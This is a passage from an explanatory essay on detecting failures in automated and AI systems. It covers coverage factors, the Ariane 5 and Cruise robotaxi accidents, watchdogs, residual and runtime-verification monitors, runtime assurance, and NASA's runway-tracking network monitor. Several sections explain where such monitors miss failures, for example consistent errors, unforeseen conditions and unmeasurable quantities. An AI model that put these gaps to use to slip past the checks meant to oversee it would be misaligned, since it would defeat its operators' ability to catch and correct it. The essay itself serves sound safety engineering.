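If a switch turned the landing aid off at moments unrelated to the aid's behaviour, it could prevent every landing on a false runway only by turning the aid off at every landing. Turning it off half the time would prevent half of the bad landings but also spoil half of the good ones. To stop only the bad approaches, a response must be triggered by something that differs between good and bad ones. That difference is the signal, and detection means noticing it, even with something as crude as a tripwire.

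Anyone or anything that operates the switch must first detect the problem. A pilot has to see the road. An automatic cut-out needs a measurement and a limit, as a stock exchange's circuit breaker does. A landing aid that withdraws its own output needs some internal quantity that changes when the output is wrong, because otherwise nothing can trigger the withdrawal.

The Pentagon's advisers allowed for an automatic off switch after a public debate. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the debate seemed to be about whether AI weapons without such a switch would have to be slow enough for a person to intervene. Both a person and an automatic switch need a signal that the system is behaving in unintended ways, though the choice between them affects how quickly the signal must arrive and by what route.

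Majority voting looks like a counterexample. *Means for dependability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, describes a common arrangement in which three units do the same calculation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If one unit fails, the output stays correct without anyone having to notice. The voter does the same thing whether or not a unit has failed, so it does not need to detect the failure.

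Majority voting can tolerate failures without detecting them, but it has two weaknesses. If one unit fails unnoticed, the next failure may leave the voter without a correct majority. According to the slides, masking failures in this way can conceal a "progressive and eventually fatal" loss of spare units, which is why practical designs usually combine voting with detection. Voting also works only if the units fail separately. Three copies of the landing aid's network, given the same picture, would all choose the motorway, and the voter would accept that wrong answer.

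### Coverage

The probability that a response averts harm is the probability that someone or something detects the failure in time, multiplied by the probability that the response then works. Since no probability exceeds one, the product cannot exceed the probability of timely detection. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of false runways in time and crews then climb away safely in 95 per cent of those cases, the response averts 85.5 per cent of the accidents, and it would avert 90 per cent if crews always climbed away safely.

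Bouricius, Carter and Schneider at IBM introduced a measure of this kind in 1969, in their work on computers that repair themselves by switching in spare parts. Their *coverage factor* summarises the whole recovery process in one number. Bobbio's *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (1990) gives their definition as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. The Pisa slides use a narrower sense, the probability of detecting a problem when it occurs. When recovery depends on detection, the narrower figure is at least as high as the broader one, because the system can't switch in a spare for a failure it hasn't detected.

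The effect is easiest to see with one main unit and one backup. Each fails with probability *q*, independently of the other, and the backup takes over only if the main unit's failure is detected, which happens with probability *c*. The main unit must fail for the pair to fail. After that there are two ways to lose the pair:

- The failure goes undetected, with probability 1 − *c*, and the backup never takes over.
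- The failure is detected, with probability *c*, but the backup also fails, with probability *q*.

The probability that the pair fails is therefore *q*(1 − *c* + *cq*). The table gives the results for units that each fail once in a thousand missions.

| Coverage *c* | Pair fails with probability | The same with a perfect backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 0.99 | about 0.000011 | 0.00001 |
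| 0.9 | about 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | about 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With perfect detection, the backup makes the system a thousand times more reliable. If detection misses one failure in a hundred, that factor falls to about 90, and if it misses one in ten, to about ten. When 99 per cent of failures are detected, money spent on a better backup is largely wasted, because even a perfect one would lower the probability of system failure by only about 9 per cent. Detecting 99.9 per cent of failures instead would lower it by more than 80 per cent.

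Real systems show the same pattern. Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, studied a flight-control system that could compensate for damage to its control surfaces. Wu used coverage in the broad sense, which includes successful recovery. With perfect coverage of surface failures, the probability of losing control was about one in ten billion. At 85 per cent coverage, it was about one in a million, 10,000 times higher.

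Coverage also depended on how the system looked for failures. For the computers that drove the control surfaces, Wu took figures from test data: 0.99 when three units voted, 0.89 when two units compared results, and 0.75 when a single unit monitored itself. If two units disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which unit is faulty. A single unit has no other results to compare with its own.

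Wu also found that cutting these computers from four to three slightly improved reliability. Four units produce a first failure more often than three do, and the system can mishandle any failure. Wu's formula multiplies the number of units by the share of first failures that the system fails to cover, which gives 4 × 0.008 = 0.032 for four units and 3 × 0.01 = 0.030 for three. Adding a spare can therefore reduce reliability if detection doesn't improve along with it.

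### Safeguards that work without detection

The most serious objection to a general requirement for detection is that some safeguards limit harm whether or not anyone notices that a system is misbehaving. These safeguards are often cheaper and more dependable than a monitor.

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The system cannot take certain actions, or can use only so much force | Harm from the actions it may take |
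| Expiry date | The system stops working after a set time | Harm before that time |
| Inherently safe design | The system has too little energy, speed or authority to do serious harm | Little, but the system is also less useful |
| Deactivation on loss of contact | The system stops when it no longer receives its operators' signal | Harm while the signal is good |

A landmine that deactivates itself after thirty days is harmless from then on, even if no one remembers where it is. A monitor could hardly match that protection. Before then, however, the mine will explode whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and the time limit does nothing to prevent this.

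The natural safeguard for the landing aid is to disconnect it from the autopilot, so that it only draws a marker on the pilot's display. The aid can then no longer steer an aircraft towards a motorway, but a pilot following the marker might, so the safety of the landing now depends on the pilot noticing that the marker is wrong. The layered authorisation that the Pentagon's advisers suggested similarly relies on a person to detect errors. A second officer who must approve an attack can prevent a mistaken one only by seeing that something is wrong with it.

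The Arms Control Association urged the Pentagon's advisers to back a rule that autonomous weapons deactivate when they lose contact. This rule requires detecting a broken radio link, which is much easier than detecting bad behaviour. But loss of contact is an unreliable sign of bad behaviour, because a weapon can attack the wrong target while connected, and one that has lost contact may be working as intended. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, counts the ability to operate where communications are denied among the benefits of autonomy. A weapon that shuts down whenever an enemy jams its radio loses that benefit and gives the enemy an easy way to disable it.

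This objection narrows the argument. If permissions, design and time limits ensure that a system can cause nothing worse than a nuisance, the case for also requiring detection is weak. The Defense Innovation Board made a similar concession in its footnote on low-risk uses. The argument applies to systems that cannot be useful without enough power to do serious harm, such as cars, aircraft controls and weapons.

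### Proof of correctness in advance

A formal proof might establish that a program is safe even if testing cannot, because a proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on proof. The first is that a proof may contain a mistake, and someone who learns that it does still knows nothing about how often the program fails. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, and computer-checked proofs have done so. The second, more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, but the product has to work in the real world, which may differ from that description. Bridge engineers allow for such differences by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no comparable margin.

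A proof that the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software met its detailed requirements would not have made the aircraft safe, because the requirements themselves were dangerous. For the landing aid, nobody can even write down the theorem to be proved, because it would have to state, in terms of pixel brightness, what distinguishes a runway from a lit road in the rain.

Proof can still remove whole classes of fault, such as numbers that overflow the space set aside for them, which leaves less for a monitor to catch. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. People usually use machine learning for the opposite kind of problem, where nobody could write the rules by hand.

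### Ariane 5: a detected error and a fatal response

A system can fail even when detection works perfectly. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, including a routine that served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds.

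Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than its predecessor, and a number in the useless routine grew too large for its 16 bits of memory. Each unit detected the error. The specification required a unit in this situation to report the failure, record it and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first and the active one followed 72 milliseconds later, which left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated the active unit's final output, a diagnostic message, as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sideways into the airflow and broke up.

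The Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's attitude. Ariane's engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults. These seldom affect two units at once, so switching to the backup made sense, but a design fault is present in both units from the start.

The coverage formula does not hold here for the same reason. It assumes that the backup fails independently of the active unit. Ariane's backup was almost certain to fail whenever the active unit did, so the pair was no more reliable than one unit, even with perfect detection.

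The Board wrote that a ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed this failure. Nobody ran one, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

Stopping a faulty component is sometimes better than keeping it running. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, found that trying to recover a component after an error, as if the problem were temporary, can make a system less reliable than removing the component immediately. The better response depends on the type of fault and on what else is available, and the error signal on Ariane 5 gave no information about either.

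### The Cruise collision: an impact that the car misclassified

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports by investigators Cruise had hired. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her underneath it for 20 feet (six metres).

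The car had registered the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic after many types of collision and stay where it was after others, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

An alarm is enough when there is only one sensible response, as when a pilot climbs away from a false runway. The Cruise car could either pull over or stay where it was. Pulling over is appropriate after a scraped door but terrible for a person under the wheels, so the car needed some diagnosis before it could respond safely, and it moved without one. The company's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without their approval.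 Staying still until someone had looked would have been the safer default, since a stationary car in traffic is mostly an obstruction.

A much simpler check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was holding the car back and one front wheel began to spin, so the software registered that the car was not moving as commanded. It switched to a degraded mode and brought the car to a gradual stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check only compared the commanded motion with the actual motion, but that was enough to reveal a problem that the cameras and the collision software had missed, although her legs were visible to one camera throughout.

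Cruise's investigators identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts would not have raised an alarm. The company later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers relying only on test drives would have had to cover a comparable distance to find the problem.

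### Harm that comes too quickly to interrupt

The same accident shows that detection can help even when harm seems too fast or too final. The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and according to Koopman's timeline, braking at that moment would have avoided the impact. The car's software predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before the impact and sent the braking command at 0.25 seconds, when braking could barely slow the car. But the dragging that followed lasted seven seconds, and any check that recognised what was happening could have prevented or shortened it.

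People often call an accident too fast to interrupt when only its first stage was too fast. When all of the harm is instantaneous, timely detection is very unlikely, so a response that depends on it has almost no benefit, and a monitor added only for compliance would be worthless. A system that can do such harm must instead rely on limits that work without detection, or its owners should not use it where it can do that harm.

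Sometimes the precursors of a harm can be detected before the harm occurs. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in front of the other car, and it had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before its own impact. But its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. An attentive driver might have slowed down at that point.

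### False confidence in monitors

A monitor can also make a system more dangerous by encouraging people to trust the system more. Suppose a monitor catches nine in ten of the landing aid's dangerous failures, and the airline responds by using the aid ten times as often in conditions where it tends to fail. As many failures get through as before. If the airline used the aid even more often in those conditions, there would be more accidents than with no monitor.

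Names can add to the problem. The driverless car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that the Cruise taxi was trying to reach by pulling over. Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk is not necessarily minimal.

Coverage figures are also hard to trust. Wu says coverage depends heavily on the scenario and is very difficult to estimate, and suggests measuring it by simulating many failures and counting the unsuccessful recoveries. This avoids the million-year wait, because testers can cause failures on purpose. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than one failure in a thousand, they need about 3,000 simulated failures without a miss. But the result applies only to failures like the simulated ones, so a monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of those may still catch none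 of a kind its designers didn't anticipate.

These are good reasons to measure honestly how well monitors work and to keep other safeguards after adding one, but they are weaker reasons to do without a monitor. An airline that removes the monitor and keeps using the aid in the rain is worse off than before. If it also stops using the aid in the rain, its safety comes from that limit, which it could have combined with the monitor.

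### The value of detection without a shutdown

An alarm can trigger responses other than stopping the system. Often the system can continue with less capacity, which engineers call *graceful degradation*. Bobbio describes a computer that loses one of its modules, rearranges itself to run on the remaining ones, and delivers a reduced service. Such responses are especially valuable for systems with no safe way to stop, and one might have saved Ariane 5.

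Detection also makes repair possible. When the Ariane units detected the error, they recorded it in permanent memory before the shutdown that led to the loss of the rocket. Searchers recovered both units near the launch site, and the stored data helped the Board explain the accident within six weeks.

A software repair can protect many machines at once. After the San Francisco collision, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. It then recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems and prepared an update. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running the updated software. This work came too late to help the pedestrian, but it could protect others, and it would have been worth doing even if the cars had had no stop function.

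This kind of repair depends on the news reaching people who can act on it. Koopman writes that the contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Later that morning, the company met Californian officials. On 24 October, the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise reported that one of the state's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose at that meeting that its car had moved forward again and dragged the pedestrian.

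## Checking a running system against written rules

The check that finally stopped the Cruise taxi worked because engineers had written a rule that a car commanded to move should move. Engineers have long known how to detect departures from correct behaviour when it can be stated this plainly. The simplest methods check only that a program is still running.

### Timers, limits and comparisons

A *watchdog timer* is a counter that restarts a computer if it runs out, which happens when a program hangs and stops resetting it. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), from a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, covers several kinds. A timeout watchdog must receive a certain value before a deadline. A window watchdog also rejects a value that arrives too early, so it catches a program that is running too fast. A question-answer watchdog sends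 a random number and must receive a matching answer in time, which a program stuck repeating one signal cannot give.

A watchdog also needs its own clock. If it shares the processor's clock and that clock stops, the watchdog stops too and cannot restart the system. AUTOSAR therefore allows for a second watchdog outside the processor.

Timing checks can also cover the steps within a program. Programmers insert *checkpoints*, lines of code that signal when the program reaches a certain place. The landing aid might have checkpoints where an image arrives, where the network finishes, and where the position goes to the autopilot. A monitor can then check how often the program reaches a checkpoint, how long it takes between two of them, and whether it passes them in a permitted order. If the aid sent a position without running the network, the order would be wrong. A single checkpoint at the start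 of a routine shows only that the routine starts on time. As AUTOSAR notes in an overview of its safety measures, checkpoints at every branch reveal more but make the monitor large and complicated to configure.

Such monitors can miss faults too. AUTOSAR's check on the time between two checkpoints used to calculate that time only when the program reached the second one, so if the program hung in between, the check never failed. A November 2019 release added timeout detection, according to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020).

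The landing aid would have passed all of these checks on the evening of the motorway incident, and restarting it would not have filled the gap in its training.

Other checks examine the values. A *range limit* rejects a value that could not be right, such as an engine coolant temperature of 400 degrees. A *rate limit* rejects a change that is too fast, such as a rise of 40 degrees in a second. The California Code of Regulations requires range checks on car components that affect emissions. These checks must run continuously unless the regulator has approved an exception, and must normally sample the signal at least twice a second. The car's computer typically confirms a fault only after detecting it on a second drive. This filters out brief glitches but delays confirmation. The delay matters little for exhaust emissions, but it would make the check useless during an aircraft's final approach.

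A value can be in range and still be wrong. *40 CFR 86.1806-05*, a US federal rule on vehicle emissions, therefore also requires a car's computer to make "rationality checks", which compare an input with what other sensors report, and "functionality checks", which test whether a component responds properly to a command. NYVIP3's *OBD II Readiness Monitors*, a guide for New York's vehicle inspections, gives the brake switch as an input that relies on a rationality check. The switch reads only "on" or "off", and both values are always in range. But if it reads "on" while the car accelerates from rest to motorway speed, it is probably faulty, since drivers rarely brake throughout such an acceleration.

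The program that looks up the landing aid's runway in a database is also a rationality check. Such a check can often use a cruder measurement than the function it protects. Satellite position and a list of airfields are not accurate enough for landing an aircraft, but they are accurate enough to tell a runway from a motorway.

A monitor can compare two sensors that measure the same quantity, but it has to tolerate some disagreement. If each sensor is accurate to half a degree, two working sensors can differ by a whole degree, so any tighter limit will cause false alarms. With the limit set at one degree, a faulty sensor could be almost one and a half degrees out without being detected. With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading, which one faulty sensor cannot shift far, and treat a sensor that is far from the middle as faulty. Like majority voting, all such comparisons miss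 an error that the sensors share.

### Predicting the output

Fixed limits are loose because they have to allow every value that could be right in any situation. *Model-based fault detection* makes a tighter check possible by using a mathematical model to predict what the output should be in the current situation. The monitor subtracts the measured output from the prediction. The difference, or *residual*, should stay near zero when the system is working correctly, although noise and approximations keep it from being exactly zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction.

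Suppose the landing aid also reports the distance to the near end of the runway, and the aircraft is approaching at a steady 70 metres per second. The distance should shrink by 70 metres every second. The model starts from 3,000 metres, and the engineers have set the threshold at 50 metres. In the fourth second, the network switches from the runway to a lit road in front of it.

| Second | Predicted distance (m) | Reported distance (m) | Residual (m) | Alarm |
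|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,930 | 2,938 | −8 | no |
| 2 | 2,860 | 2,851 | 9 | no |
| 3 | 2,790 | 2,784 | 6 | no |
| 4 | 2,720 | 2,310 | 410 | yes |
| 5 | 2,650 | 2,241 | 409 | yes |

A range limit would have accepted all of these reports, since 2,310 metres is a plausible distance to a runway. A rate limit would have caught the jump but could miss a slow drift. If the reported distance had drifted from the true one by 10 metres each second, no single step would have looked strange, but the residual would have passed 50 metres in the sixth second.

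The model has to use the reports without relying on them too heavily. If it started each second from the last report, it would predict 2,240 metres for the fifth second. The reported 2,241 would differ by only one metre, and the alarm would stop after one second. If the model ignored the reports, small errors would build up. An error of 1.4 metres per second in the measured speed would push the residual past 50 metres after 36 seconds, even with nothing wrong with the aid.

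Engineers usually compromise by correcting each prediction by a fraction of the last residual. With a fraction of one tenth, that speed error produces a harmless steady residual of about 14 metres, while the 410-metre jump keeps the alarm on for about 20 seconds. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, calculates the best fraction from the expected errors of the model and the sensors.

This monitor works only because the network's mistake changed halfway through the descent. If the network had picked the motorway from the start, the distance to the motorway would also have shrunk by 70 metres every second, and the residual would have stayed near zero throughout. A residual monitor detects only sensor reports that are inconsistent with its model, so it misses consistent mistakes.

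### Turning a requirement into a monitor

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events rather than a single value. *Runtime verification* means writing such a requirement in a formal language, automatically generating a monitor from it, and running the monitor on events as they happen. Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* recommends it even for systems that engineers have already proved correct, partly to check the assumptions behind the proof.

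The formal language is usually a *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and either can carry a time limit. Take an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself, and let *d* be its deviation from the centreline in metres. The requirement "if the deviation exceeds 2 metres, it returns below 2 metres within 3 seconds" becomes:

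□(*d* > 2 → ◇[0, 3 s] *d* < 2)

The formula means that whenever *d* is above 2, *d* is below 2 at some moment in the next 3 seconds. Unlike the English sentence, it also makes clear that a deviation of exactly 2 metres neither starts the 3-second period nor ends it.

The monitor for this rule is a small machine with three states. It begins in "clear". When the deviation exceeds 2 metres, it moves to "waiting" and stores the time. If the deviation falls below 2 metres, it goes back to "clear", and if 3 seconds pass without that happening, it moves to "violated" and raises the alarm. Here it runs on one reading per second:

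| Second | Deviation (m) | State of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | clear |
| 1 | 2.3 | waiting, until second 4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | waiting |
| 3 | 1.7 | clear |
| 4 | 2.2 | waiting, until second 7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | waiting |
| 6 | 2.8 | waiting |
| 7 | 2.4 | violated |

Every reading above 2 metres starts its own 3-second deadline, so the readings at seconds 5 and 6 have deadlines as well. A return below 2 metres meets all the deadlines at once, and the oldest always expires first, so the monitor has to store only one state and one time, however long the aircraft taxis. For rules without time limits, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a procedure that produces the smallest possible monitor of this kind.

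Between seconds 4 and 7, nobody could have known whether the aircraft would obey the rule. To handle such cases, Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The monitor can never return "true" for this rule while the aircraft is moving, because the aircraft might break it in the next few seconds. If the monitor reports no violation, that means only that the aircraft hasn't broken the rule so far.

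The rule also permits some bad driving. An aircraft could satisfy it while weaving all the way down the runway, swinging out to 2.9 metres and coming back to 1.9 for an instant every 3 seconds. Someone has to foresee this and write a second rule that forbids such oscillation.

### Violations that show in finite time

Some requirements cannot be monitored this way, however good the sensors. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the reason precise by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it.

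A *safety property* forbids some bad thing. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. "The aircraft never leaves the runway" is a safety property, because once a wheel is on the grass, steering back cannot make the statement true again. The term is technical, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. For example, "the program handles requests in the order they arrive" is also a safety property.

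A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the aircraft eventually reaches the end of the runway". No finite observation can prove a violation, because any run observed so far could still continue in a way that satisfies the property. For example, an aircraft that has stood still for an hour could still set off and reach the end of the runway.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "The aircraft stays on the runway until it reaches the end" requires that the aircraft never leaves the runway before the end and that it eventually gets there. A monitor can check the first requirement but not the second. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The aircraft reaches the end within five minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect a violation once the five minutes are up.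 Similarly, a monitor can check the rule about returning to the centreline only because the rule includes the words "within 3 seconds". Somebody has to choose the deadline, though, and one that is too short will cause false alarms.

A related question is which rules a mechanism can enforce by observing a program and halting it before a forbidden step. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised exactly which ones, and as Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, they must be safety properties. Slides titled *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give everyday examples. A monitor can enforce the rule that only Alice may read a certain file, or that a program sends no message after reading it. It cannot enforce the following:

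- *Every request gets a response.* This is a liveness property.
- *The average execution time is 3 seconds.* After any finite stretch of slow runs, faster ones could still bring the average back.
- *The value of* x *is not correlated with the value of* y. A correlation belongs to many runs taken together, and no single run has one or lacks one.

The last example matters for AI systems that make decisions about people. A requirement that a hiring system's scores should not depend on an applicant's sex is largely about correlation. An auditor can look for a violation in the records of 10,000 applications, but a monitor that checks one application at a time cannot find one.

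Rules are also harder to enforce in the physical world than inside a computer. An operating system can prevent a violation by refusing to open a file. No such refusal can stop an aircraft from drifting towards the grass, so even a monitor that reports the exact moment a wheel leaves the runway is too late to prevent the violation.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. Engineers have verified the other, which is simpler and performs modestly. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still return the system to safety from its current state. The monitor switches to the simple controller before that stops being possible.

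The monitor therefore doesn't have to check whether the complex controller's decisions are correct. It can allow the controller to behave unusually in the middle of the runway, where there is room to recover, and has to restrict it only near the limit of what the simple controller can handle.

That limit depends on how the system is moving. Suppose the edge of the runway is 20 metres from the centreline. The simple controller needs 1.5 seconds to take over, and can then reduce the aircraft's sideways speed by 0.5 metres per second each second. An aircraft drifting sideways at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres before the takeover and another 4 while slowing down, so the monitor must switch when the aircraft is at least 7 metres from the edge. At 4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 6 metres and then 16, a total of 22, so it would leave the runway even if the monitor switched at the centreline.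 A rule about position alone would not detect this case, so the monitor has to consider position and speed together.

Aviation has adopted the same idea, called *runtime assurance*. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes the relevant standard, ASTM F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The standard treats the output of an AI component as "unassured" even when the inputs are sound. The monitor is conventional software with its own certification. When it finds that the AI component can no longer be trusted, a switch passes control to an assured fallback, which keeps the aircraft safe but may restrict what it can do.

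This arrangement lets engineers verify a monitor, a switch and a fallback instead of a neural network, which is much larger and which nobody knows how to verify fully. The fallback still has to work. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but the landing aid's fallback is to climb away, which is possible only while the aircraft has enough height and speed. The switch can also do harm if it suddenly jerks the controls or keeps flipping back and forth.

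### NASA's runway experiments

He and Schumann applied this design to a neural network that guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway. The network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A simple conventional controller then steers. The experiments took place in a flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so a statistical program chose the most informative runs, mainly those near the boundary between success and failure. The researchers used the results to set the limits in the monitor's rules.

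The 2024 study lists 28 rules, many of them in temporal logic, which the monitor checks once a second. They cover more than the network's output:

| Subject of the rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| The aircraft | When it is near the right edge, it must not keep pointing further right for more than 10 seconds |
| The network's output | The estimates must keep changing, but must not jump about |
| Operating conditions | The time is between 9 am and 2.30 pm, the runway is an approved one, and the picture is not too foggy |
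| Camera faults | The picture is neither too dark nor too bright, and nothing blocks a critical part of it for long |
| The switch | It must not alternate too often between components |

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an earlier study of the same system by He, Schumann and Yu, measured how often the aircraft stayed within a given distance of the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 metres), about half within 40 feet, and all within 50. Runs that began left of the centreline went much better than those that began to the right. The difference may be due to the training data, the position of the camera or the design of the controller.

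The network's performance depended heavily on the time of day, because the designers had trained it only on pictures taken at 9 am. Earlier in the morning, the pictures were too dark for it. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway in front of the camera, and the guidance effectively stopped working.

The researchers based the time-of-day rule on this finding. The rule is easy to check, but it uses the time only as a proxy for the light. The shadow would fall elsewhere in another season or on a runway that points another way. The permitted hours also look generous. The rule allows the system to run until 2.30 pm, although He and Schumann report that performance dropped after 2 pm, and the earlier study found it satisfactory only until around 1 pm.

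Dirt on the lens, tested as a black patch in the picture, made little difference in most places but caused failures in a few areas, notably near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore locates the patch with a conventional algorithm, compares its position with a map of the risky areas, and reacts only if the patch stays in one of them. A rule against any dirt would have been simpler but would have caused many false alarms.

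The system has a second trained network, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears in an area that is critical for the first network, the monitor switches to the second, and it uses the conventional fallback only if neither network is good enough. This departs from the original standard, whose fallback is always an assured component. He and Schumann argue that the monitor provides the assurance instead, but it does so only to the extent that its rules cover the ways the second network can fail.

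Neither study reports how many failures the monitor missed or how often it raised a false alarm. The studies show that engineers can build a detailed monitor for a learned component and derive its limits from tests, but they don't show how much safer the monitor makes the aircraft.

### Rules that are wrong, missing or impossible to measure

Formal rules can contain mistakes like any other software. He and colleagues give a rule that should raise an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for over 10 seconds. Their formula, with *h* for the heading error and U for "until", is:

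□((|*h*| > 10°) U[0, 9 s] (|*h*| ≤ 8°))

Taken literally, the formula requires that at every moment the error is either at most 8 degrees, or above 10 degrees and staying there until it drops to 8 or less. A steady error of 9 degrees would break the rule at once, and so would an ordinary recovery from 12 degrees to 7 as it passed through 9. An "if, then within" formula, like the one for the centreline, would fit the description better. A simulation would soon expose this mistake, because the monitor would raise too many alarms. A formula that was too permissive would be harder to notice, because the only sign would be missing alarms.

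The quantities in a rule must also be measurable while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring*, a guide from the Austrian research institute AIT, states that the monitor must be able to observe every signal the requirement mentions. Boeing's ban on "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the 737 MAX does not meet this condition.

The NASA monitor has the same difficulty with the aircraft's position, the quantity that matters most. The researchers knew the exact position in the simulator, but on a real runway the monitor would have only data from the system's own sensors and software. The 2024 version added a navigation source such as GPS, but its rules use this source only for the starting position and the forward speed. If the network's estimate shifted smoothly by 5 metres halfway down the runway, the controller would steer the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline while the estimate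 still placed it in the middle. The estimate would stay within range and would not jump, and the monitor would have no second measurement to compare it with. A rule comparing the estimate with the navigation source throughout the run could reveal the shift if the source was accurate enough.

The rules about shadows and dirt exist because somebody thought to test for those conditions. He et al. write that the same method could cover wet runways, snow and cloudy skies, but they did not test these conditions. At eleven in the morning, with a clean lens, a network that followed the bright reflection of a light on a wet runway might satisfy all 28 rules and still steer onto the grass.

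## Detecting failures in learned components that have no full specification

Engineers could always add more rules to a list like the one in NASA's runway monitor, and they usually choose a neural network for a task because they can't write out all the rules. To detect the network's failures, they mostly use monitors that learn from examples what normal operation looks like. These monitors make far more mistakes than a rule about a stuck brake switch.

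### Why rules run out

Some safety goals translate easily into rules. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Engineers can use a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, compare it with the robot's braking distance, and have the robot stop when no margin is left between the two.

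The same approach fails for a car's emergency braking system. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser reading does not distinguish the two. A rule that stopped the car for every obstacle would make it useless in traffic. A camera image does contain the difference, but writing a rule about pixels that captures it is no easier than writing one that separates a runway from a lit road. Only the neural network that the rule was supposed to check can tell a pedestrian from a vehicle.

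Rules about the network's internal workings face a different problem because the numbers inside the network have no stated meaning. A monitor can read every number the network computes as an image passes through its layers. But while an engine coolant temperature of 400 degrees is plainly impossible, nobody can say whether the 214th number in the ninth layer should stay below 3, or what it would mean for a landing if it didn't.

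Many networks also attach a confidence score to each output. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so a monitor can't accept every output with a high score.

### Three sets of inputs

The monitors that engineers build instead differ in which inputs they are meant to accept. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by three sets:

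- The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the component to work. An operating-domain monitor rejects inputs from outside it.
- The *training distribution* is the set of inputs that resemble the data on which the network learned. An *out-of-distribution* monitor rejects inputs that do not resemble them.
- The *model scope* is the set of inputs for which this particular network gives the right output. An *out-of-model-scope* monitor tries to reject the rest. Another network trained on the same data would have a different scope.

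Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operating domain, because engineers are supposed to collect training data that represent the domain. The model scope only partly overlaps the training distribution, because the network gets some unfamiliar inputs right, which engineers call generalisation, and some familiar ones wrong.

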